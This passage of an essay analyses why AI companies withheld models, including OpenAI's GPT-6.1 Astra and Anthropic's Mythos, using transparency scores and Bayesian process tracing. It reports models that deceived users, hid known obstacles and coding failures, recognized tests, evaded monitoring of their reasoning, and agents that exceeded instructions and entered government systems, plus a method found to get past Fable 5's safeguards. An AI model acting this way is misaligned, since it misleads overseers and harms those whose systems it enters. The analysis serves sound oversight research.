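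These measures predated the decision, so OpenAI had not chosen them to suit it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the earlier model, appeared on 3 September and included tests of whether the model obeyed restrictions and avoided deceiving users. In one test, researchers gave a model very hard hacking tasks and planted a tempting target in the surrounding security system to see whether it would attack that instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, tried to attack the target in 56% of tests when run without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had therefore told customers that its models were getting better at doing only what they were authorized to do. It then found that the next model was worse, and did not release it.

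Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI less than cancelling a flagship model would cost most companies. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, so it had new products to sell. According to *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the earlier model, GPT-6.1 could largely be trained within a week. Davis (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, summarizing The Wall Street Journal, wrote that OpenAI would keep using the same base model for research. On 26 October, OpenAI published a safety report for another model in the family, GPT-6.1 Terra.

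OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Its customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a better model, depending on when in October OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1. OpenAI gave up several weeks of extra sales, but not the whole value of the improvement.

Recent incidents also made the decision to hold the model back more attractive. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites. *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety* (Young, 2026) reported the decision together with OpenAI's apology for how it had responded to breaches of Australian government systems. Another breach, by a model that had failed OpenAI's own tests for this kind of behavior, would have been very hard to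 defend, so even a company that cared only about its reputation might have held the model back. But the incidents were also evidence about risk, because they showed that a tendency to exceed instructions could lead to real break-ins.

The next day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was due at a White House meeting between AI executives and President Trump, and Sam Altman was due to open the company's annual developer conference. Both events gave OpenAI a reason to announce a responsible decision on 28 September. They explain the decision itself less convincingly, because a company that wanted only to get through an awkward week could have launched the model later in October, which OpenAI did not do.

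The planned share offering could explain OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1, but it could also have explained a release. Investors want growing revenue, which favors a launch, but they also fear lawsuits, which favors caution. The offering therefore does not favor either explanation.

Jackson thought OpenAI deserved a fair amount of credit but objected to a private company making such a choice alone. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the decision less remarkable. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, he compared it to a carmaker refusing to sell a vehicle whose brakes sometimes fail. He also said the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

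### GPT-6.2 on the same two measures

If OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 because of what its tests found, we would expect it to apply the same standard to the next model. According to OpenAI's safety report, as summarized by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those that simulate work by agents, but it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work.

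GPT-6.2 had apparently returned to about the level of the last model OpenAI had released in staying within its authorization, but it was less honest in at least one respect. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a report in The New Stack that it was twice as likely to hide coding failures, without naming the comparison model.

OpenAI may still have been consistent. GPT-6.2 could be much more honest than GPT-6.1 and slightly less honest than GPT-6, and a company can reasonably accept a small decline on one test. But these comparisons use GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model on sale, as the baseline. Without GPT-6.1's scores, we can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the fault that stopped the October launch or became more willing to accept it.

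The report also gives reasons to doubt the favorable results. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test may behave differently in actual use. Mowshowitz argued that similar scores therefore meant OpenAI was losing ground. It counts somewhat in OpenAI's favor that it disclosed these weaknesses on launch day, when they could only have discouraged customers.

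### Withheld attacks on cryptography

Outsiders judging OpenAI's decisions about Astra had to rely mostly on the company's description of the danger. But a government body was able to confirm the danger behind a decision that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December 2026. In their "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography", the companies wrote that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

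According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. US officials had briefed the agency. Like the companies, it saw no immediate threat to the public. On 2 December the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards. The companies said the discoveries did not affect those standards.

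This confirmation addresses one of the main objections to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, that nobody independent could check whether the model was dangerous. It also makes it very unlikely that the companies exaggerated an ordinary result to advertise their models. The companies also moved up their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027, which would be wasted effort if they did not believe the weaknesses were real.

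Anthropic's treatment of another result suggests that it decided whether to publish based on the danger. On 30 November it published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. One described a new attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack did not break the US standards based on lattices. Five days later, Anthropic withheld an attack on algorithms that people were using.

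However, confirming the danger does not establish the companies' motive. Publishing a method for breaking widely used encryption would have angered governments and customers and might have led to lawsuits. The companies lost some scientific credit by withholding it, but still received much of the publicity. A company that cared only about its own interests would almost certainly have withheld it too, so the decision fails the separating condition even though the stated reason was true.

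### Scores for the White House and Seoul commitments

Researchers have checked whether companies routinely keep their promises. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting on the models' abilities and limits. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their behavior. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

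A zero for security means that the researchers found no public evidence of the protection they were looking for. The company may still have protected its weights, and it may have a good reason not to describe its defenses to potential thieves. The study therefore measures how well companies show that they kept their promises, so a careful but secretive company can score below a careless one that publishes a lot. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form others can verify.

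At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined them later. The low scores from Stelling and colleagues show that publishing a framework was much easier than making it rigorous. xAI published only a draft by the February deadline. It promised a final version within three months but took about six.

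The Seoul signatories also promised to be transparent about how they carried out their frameworks. In August 2025, Time reported that 60 British legislators had accused Google DeepMind of breaking this promise, because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and published details of its safety tests only weeks later. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. The two sides disagreed partly because the companies had not said how soon after a release they should publish such details.

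### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The index that Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues began in 2023 scores companies on what they disclose, whether or not they promised to disclose it. The December 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point, covering subjects such as training data, computing power, risk tests and how people use the model. Companies could submit information, and the researchers collected it for those that did not.

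| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| Midjourney | 14 |
| xAI | 14 |

The average score on the index was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the fall came about because the researchers replaced many of the indicators and added companies that scored poorly, such as xAI and Alibaba. But companies that appeared in both editions also fell, Meta from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. IBM rose from 64 to 95, so a high score was still possible under the new indicators.

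The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses and do not compete to build the most capable models. They have fewer secrets that rivals would want, and their customers may insist on knowing how a model was made. DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral have published weights, but all four scored below the average. A model's weights don't reveal what data the company used or what its safety tests found.

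OpenAI's scores depended heavily on the questions. It led the White House study with 83% but scored 35 on the transparency index later the same year. The White House commitments concern safety measures that OpenAI likes to publicize, while many of the index's questions concern data and computing power, which the company has kept secret since GPT-4.

### Why restraint is harder to score

Disclosure is easier to measure than restraint because it leaves a document. Researchers can decide beforehand what to look for, search for it and score it as zero if it is missing, and other people can repeat the search. Restraint often leaves no such evidence. If a company quietly drops a dangerous model, outsiders may never learn that the model existed, and if they do, they can't easily tell whether the company dropped it because it was dangerous, too expensive or not very good.

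A score for restraint would also need a total that only the company knows:

restraint rate = models withheld ÷ models that failed the company's safety tests

Two companies could each announce one cancelled release and look equally careful, even if one withheld the only model that failed its tests and the other withheld one of five failed models and released the other four. The rate of withholding failed models would be 1 at the first company and 0.2 at the second. The second company could raise its rate by making its tests easier, because fewer models would fail.

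In the Seoul commitments, the companies promised to publish frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Anyone can check whether a company published its framework by February 2025. To check the second promise, an outsider would need the results for every model, including unreleased ones, and would have to judge whether the thresholds were sensible.

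Disclosure and restraint can also conflict. OpenAI and Anthropic would score lower on an index that rewarded publishing research methods because they withheld their attacks on cryptography, although secrecy was safer. In such cases, a trusted agency can check the finding without publishing it, as one in Britain did.

Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative welcomed OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 but told the Science Media Centre that outsiders needed a way to find out how companies make such decisions. Companies could start by publishing test results for the models they withhold, in the same format they use for the models they release. If OpenAI published GPT-6.1's results alongside those for GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, readers could see how large a decline in honesty stopped the GPT-6.1 launch and whether OpenAI accepted a similar decline in GPT-6.2 seven weeks later.

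## A combined test: Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, citing its skill at hacking. Nine weeks later it sold a model of the same class to the public. The case includes most kinds of evidence researchers have used to study other companies: dated statements, a leaked draft, a rival's decision, outside tests, prices and later conduct. None of these alone shows why Anthropic restricted the model, but an observer can estimate how much they show together.

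### Process tracing and its four tests

Process tracing is a method of testing explanations of a single case. Researchers work out what each explanation implies about the course of events, then check those implications against documents, interviews and dates. In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, Van Evera (1997) distinguished four tests by how strongly an explanation predicts a piece of evidence and how surprising that evidence would be if the explanation were false.

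Suppose detectives suspect a man of a shooting. A quarrel with the victim is a straw in the wind, which makes his guilt slightly more likely. His presence in town that day is a hoop test, because he must pass it to remain a suspect, but thousands of other people would pass it too. Finding him with the weapon moments later is a smoking gun, because an innocent man would be very unlikely to have it, though many guilty people get rid of the weapon in time. A clear recording of the shooting is doubly decisive, because it would either convict him or clear him, depending on whose face it showed.

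The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

| Test | Probability of the evidence if the explanation is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio if the evidence turns up | Likelihood ratio if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 0.72 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.05 |

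The last column divides the probability that the evidence is missing if the explanation is true by the probability that it is missing if the explanation is false. For the hoop test, this is 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1, so failing the test weakens an explanation far more than passing strengthens it.

In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) worked directly with likelihood ratios, which can take any value between these types. They compared specific rival explanations and judged each new piece of evidence in light of the evidence already counted. They cautioned that nobody can specify the probabilities unambiguously, but thought that writing them down helps people find where they disagree.

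### The restriction of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's first description of the model became public by accident. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that the company had left a draft blog post in a publicly searchable data store. In the draft, Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and planned to give organizations early access so they could strengthen their software before attackers had similar tools. It also wanted to cut the model's running costs before any general release.

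Twelve days later, on 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and six other organizations would use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain such software also received access. Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, because the same skills would help attackers. Its public explanation did not mention the running cost.

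Anthropic supported this with evidence that others could check. It said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had tested five million times. In Linux, the model had combined several flaws to take complete control of a machine. Developers had fixed the flaws in these three examples before the announcement. For many flaws not yet fixed, Anthropic published digital fingerprints of the details so that it could later prove what it had known without revealing the flaws to attackers.

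The model could also exploit flaws, which is harder than finding them. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes a test on the Firefox browser in which Anthropic's previous best model produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, its only evidence of danger was the quality of the model's writing.

Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The credits cost Anthropic less than their list price and introduced some very large customers to its most expensive model, so they are a weaker signal of sincerity than they first appear.

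Anthropic also said in the announcement that it wanted to offer "Mythos-class" models widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It would try the safeguards first on a less dangerous model in its Opus series. Outsiders could later check whether Anthropic had met this condition.

### OpenAI's vetted model

A week later OpenAI also restricted access to a cybersecurity model, but this one was a variant of its existing GPT-5.4 model. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced the variant, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer requests related to hacking. Vetted security companies, organizations and researchers would get it first. OpenAI was also expanding its wider program for verified defenders to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

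OpenAI thought its current safeguards were good enough to release its current models broadly, and it expected versions of those safeguards to be enough for the more powerful models coming soon. It restricted only the version with some safeguards removed. It also objected to having anyone "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which reads like a criticism of Anthropic's list of partners, although OpenAI did not name Anthropic.

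Two competitors treated hacking skill as a reason to vet users, and OpenAI started its program in February, before Anthropic announced Mythos. This makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the danger. But OpenAI's decision shows that restricting the whole model was not the only reasonable response. Either OpenAI's models were less dangerous, Anthropic was more cautious, or Anthropic had another reason to limit access.

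### Independent evidence about the danger

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tasks in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. On expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI also tested whether models could take over a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

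No staff defended the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview at first failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, but later became the first model to complete all of AISI's simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

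The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests to compare Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that the model was about seven months ahead of that trend in exploiting flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some scores came from Anthropic, but others came from AISI and from tests designed by outsiders.

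Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In April, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic counted more than 10,000 serious flaws that it and its partners had found. But the partners were searching much harder than before, partly with free credits, so older models might have found many of the same flaws if people had spent as much on running them.

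Some evidence supports this doubt. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as examples. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. However, recognizing a flaw in a selected piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines, and curl, which its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools, may have had few serious flaws left to find.

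Epoch AI concluded that the danger was not just hype, and that wide access would force people to fix software much faster. The tests support Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws more strongly than its claim about finding them. They do not show that Anthropic restricted the model because of the danger, since a company can withhold a dangerous model for another reason.

### The release of Fable 5

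On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, only to the existing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

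Anthropic said it had now built adequate safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers checked requests to Fable 5. If a request seemed to concern hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was notified. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around the safeguards, though AISI had made progress toward one in a short test.

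Anthropic admitted that the classifiers would sometimes block harmless work, and for the time being they redirected most requests about biology and chemistry. This made the product worse for some paying customers. In the month before the launch, the company had also moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem. Anthropic would have had little reason to do either if computing power had been the only obstacle to release.

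The launch gave equally good evidence that computing power was scarce. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, 60% less than Mythos Preview. Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, after which they would have to buy credits until Anthropic had enough capacity to include it again. The company could therefore ration a model by price without choosing its users, which weakens the argument that a shortage forced it to choose them in April. But Mythos Preview seems to have cost much more to run, so few customers might have been able to afford it if Anthropic had rationed it by price.

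### The government's order

The government order that led Anthropic to disable both models came three days after the launch. It followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter had given no details of the security concern. It argued that if the government recalled every company's models over such narrow weaknesses, nearly all new releases would halt.

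Anthropic later tested the method and found that weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from China, could identify the same flaws. AISLE had made a similar argument against Anthropic in April. Anthropic's two positions are compatible, because it had restricted Mythos Preview mainly because the model could find and exploit flaws better than weaker models could, and it said the Amazon method had not unlocked that ability. But Anthropic emphasized the model's unique abilities when explaining a restriction, and when opposing one, it emphasized that weaker models could find the same flaws.

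Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June that the Commerce Department had cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders. Three days later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the government had lifted the controls. The company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed the decision.

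The dispute is weak evidence of Anthropic's motive in April, because a company would have opposed the order whether it trusted its new safeguards or only wanted its revenue back.

### Five explanations of the April restriction

*Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reported on 7 May that Anthropic said it had restricted the model purely for safety. The leaked draft makes "purely" hard to accept, because Anthropic had planned to tell readers that the model was too expensive for a general release. Safety could still have been the main reason, although it is odd that the company had removed cyberattacks from its Responsible Scaling Policy six weeks earlier.

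Lee's column described the suspicion that Anthropic could not handle the extra demand. Dario Amodei later gave figures that make a shortage of computing power likely. In an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that the company had planned for its computing needs to grow tenfold in a year, but that revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter, a rate of about 80-fold a year. He thought getting more computing power "might just take a month or two", which is about how long Anthropic waited before releasing Fable 5.

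According to a summary of the interview, Amodei also said that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially. A large loss would be evidence that the company's stated reasons were sincere. But the loss would be smaller if Anthropic's processors were already busy serving other models, because selling Mythos widely would then have meant selling less access to those models.

The third explanation is protection against copying. Stratechery argued that distillation threatens to make the leading laboratories' expensive models interchangeable with free ones. Mythos Preview's partners, about 50 in all, were known, so they would have had a hard time copying it secretly. With Fable 5, Anthropic added a classifier against copying and limited the model's help with building rival language models. It expected the second limit to affect fewer than 0.1% of organizations and first planned to apply it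 without telling the affected users, but then made it visible.

Anthropic gave safety reasons for both measures, but the measures would protect its profits even if the model were harmless. Anthropic soon sold Fable 5 to anyone, including people who might try to copy it, which weakens the profit explanation.

The Economist's *Release tension* (April 2026) suggested that restricted access might give a laboratory power over its customers. When only one company has a valuable model and chooses who may use it, customers have a reason to stay on good terms with that company and accept its conditions. Two of the original partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access could have given them an advantage over smaller competitors. Stratechery expected Anthropic to restrict its API further in the name of safety while it built products that compete with other companies'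 software.

Anthropic imposed the requirement that business customers let it keep their data for 30 days when it thought it had the best model, which is consistent with this power. But a company that wanted lasting power over customers would probably have kept its group of partners small. Anthropic expanded the group from about 50 organizations to about 200, then released Fable 5 to the public at a lower price.

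Finally, Anthropic may have restricted the model for publicity. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus described a routine of "scare, hype, release" that he traced to GPT-2. He noted that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the April announcement and that the supposedly dangerous model was on sale two months later. Simon Willison, quoted by The Decoder, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to attract attention, but expected that the caution was justified this time.

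Marcus's argument better explains why Anthropic would publicize the restriction than why it would impose one. He dismissed the new safeguards as guardrails "tacked" on, but Anthropic had said it was waiting because it did not yet have them. The company would have received the attention whether or not it wanted it.

### Predictions and outcomes

Each explanation implied something in April about what Anthropic would do next.

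| Main reason for the restriction | What it implied in April | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | No public version until new safeguards exist; a version without them stays restricted | Both parts came true |
| Scarce computing power | Wide release once the model is cheaper to run or more processors arrive | Came true, but a restriction remained on Mythos 5, which cost the same as Fable 5 |
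| Copying | Only known users get access, or a wider release has barriers to copying | Wide release, with barriers |
| Power over customers | A small group keeps its advantage and pays a high price | Mostly failed: more partners, then a public version at a lower price |
| Publicity | Early release; outside tests find nothing unusual | Early release, but tests found an unusual ability to exploit flaws |

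Anthropic itself had stated the first prediction on 7 April, and the leaked draft had linked a general release to running costs. The other predictions deserve less weight because they are easy to write after the event to suit the outcome.

The most useful comparison is between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They were the same model at the same price, so a request to either used about the same amount of computing power. A shortage of computing power could explain limits on both, but not why Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone and kept Mythos 5 for vetted users. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 was generally available while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. In October, Anthropic created three levels of access that security professionals could apply for.

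This was a hoop test for the danger explanation. If Anthropic had sold the unprotected version to the public in June, it would have been hard to believe that danger was the main reason in April. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a company with a different motive might also have held that version back to avoid lawsuits and an obvious contradiction.

### The combined odds

To combine the evidence, suppose that one of the five reasons mattered most, and that each had a 20% chance of being that reason before the evidence was considered. This is a simplification, since danger and scarce computing power might each have been enough to stop a general release. Each number in the table is an illustrative guess at how likely the evidence would be if a given reason had been the main one.

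| Evidence | Danger | Computing power | Copying | Power over customers | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests find an unusual ability to exploit flaws | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Draft links general release to running costs | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| General release after nine weeks, 60% cheaper and rationed | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Barriers to copying | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
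| Safeguards that also block harmless work | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Unprotected version stays restricted at the same price | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the pieces of evidence are independent, the probability of seeing all of them is the product of the numbers in a column:

danger: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.0194

computing power: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0086

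Danger and computing power started out equally likely to be the main reason, so the odds of danger against computing power are 0.0194 ÷ 0.0086, or about 2.25 to 1. The odds of danger are 10 to 1 against copying, 9 to 1 against power over customers and 6.75 to 1 against publicity. Dividing each product by the sum of all five gives probabilities of 55% for danger, 25% for computing power, 8% for publicity, and 6% each for copying and power over customers. On these numbers, danger is the most likely main reason, but it is only slightly more likely than the other four combined.

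The calculation assumes that each piece of evidence adds something new, which is doubtful for the last two rows. In April, Anthropic publicly promised to build safeguards before a general release. Whatever its original motive, it would then have been embarrassed to release a model with weak safeguards or to sell the unprotected version, so the promise could have caused both results. If the strict safeguards add no evidence beyond the continued restriction, their row should be left out. That lowers the odds of danger against computing power from 2.25 to about 1.1, and the probability of danger from 55% to 38%.

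The evidence for computing power has the same problem. Anthropic's draft mentioned high running costs, and the later release came with a lower price and rationing. Both may only reflect that the model was expensive to run, whether or not the expense determined Anthropic's decision. If only the draft's row is left out, the odds of danger against computing power rise to 4.5 and the probability of danger rises to 63%. If both corrections apply, the odds return to 2.25 and the probability of danger is 46%.

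| Evidence counted | Danger against computing power | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| All six rows | 2.25 to 1 | 55% |
| Without the strict safeguards | 1.1 to 1 | 38% |
| Without the draft | 4.5 to 1 | 63% |
| Without either | 2.25 to 1 | 46% |

The starting odds matter just as much. Before looking at this evidence, someone who agreed with Marcus might have thought publicity ten times as likely as danger. The evidence favors danger by 6.75 to 1, which would reduce those odds to about 1.5 to 1, still in favor of publicity. People who accept the same facts can therefore reasonably disagree about Anthropic's motive.

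### The missing capacity forecast

The most useful missing document is the forecast of computing capacity that Anthropic's managers had when they decided to restrict Mythos Preview. It would be more reliable than a private message about motives, because managers need accurate forecasts to run the company and have little reason to make them flattering.

Suppose the forecast showed that Anthropic could have served the model to the public in April at $25 and $125 per million tokens. The probability of such a forecast might be 0.5 if danger was the main reason for withholding the model, but only 0.05 if a shortage of computing power was. The forecast would then be strong evidence against the shortage explanation, since the likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the odds of danger against shortage from 2.25 to 22.5.

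A forecast that showed a shortage would be much weaker evidence. Its probability would be 0.5 if danger was the main reason and 0.95 if computing power was, so the odds in favor of danger would fall only to about 1.2 to 1. Anthropic could have been short of processors and still unwilling to release the model even with plenty. To distinguish these possibilities, an observer would also need a record of what the managers planned to do once more processors arrived. A general release date based only on processor deliveries would make the danger explanation much less likely, while one that depended on tests of the safeguards would make it much more likely.

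A future model could provide similar evidence without a leak if Anthropic had the capacity to serve it to everyone but its safeguards had failed their tests. Withholding that model while a competitor sold a similar one would be hard to explain by a shortage, and releasing it would suggest that safeguards had mattered less in April than Anthropic said.
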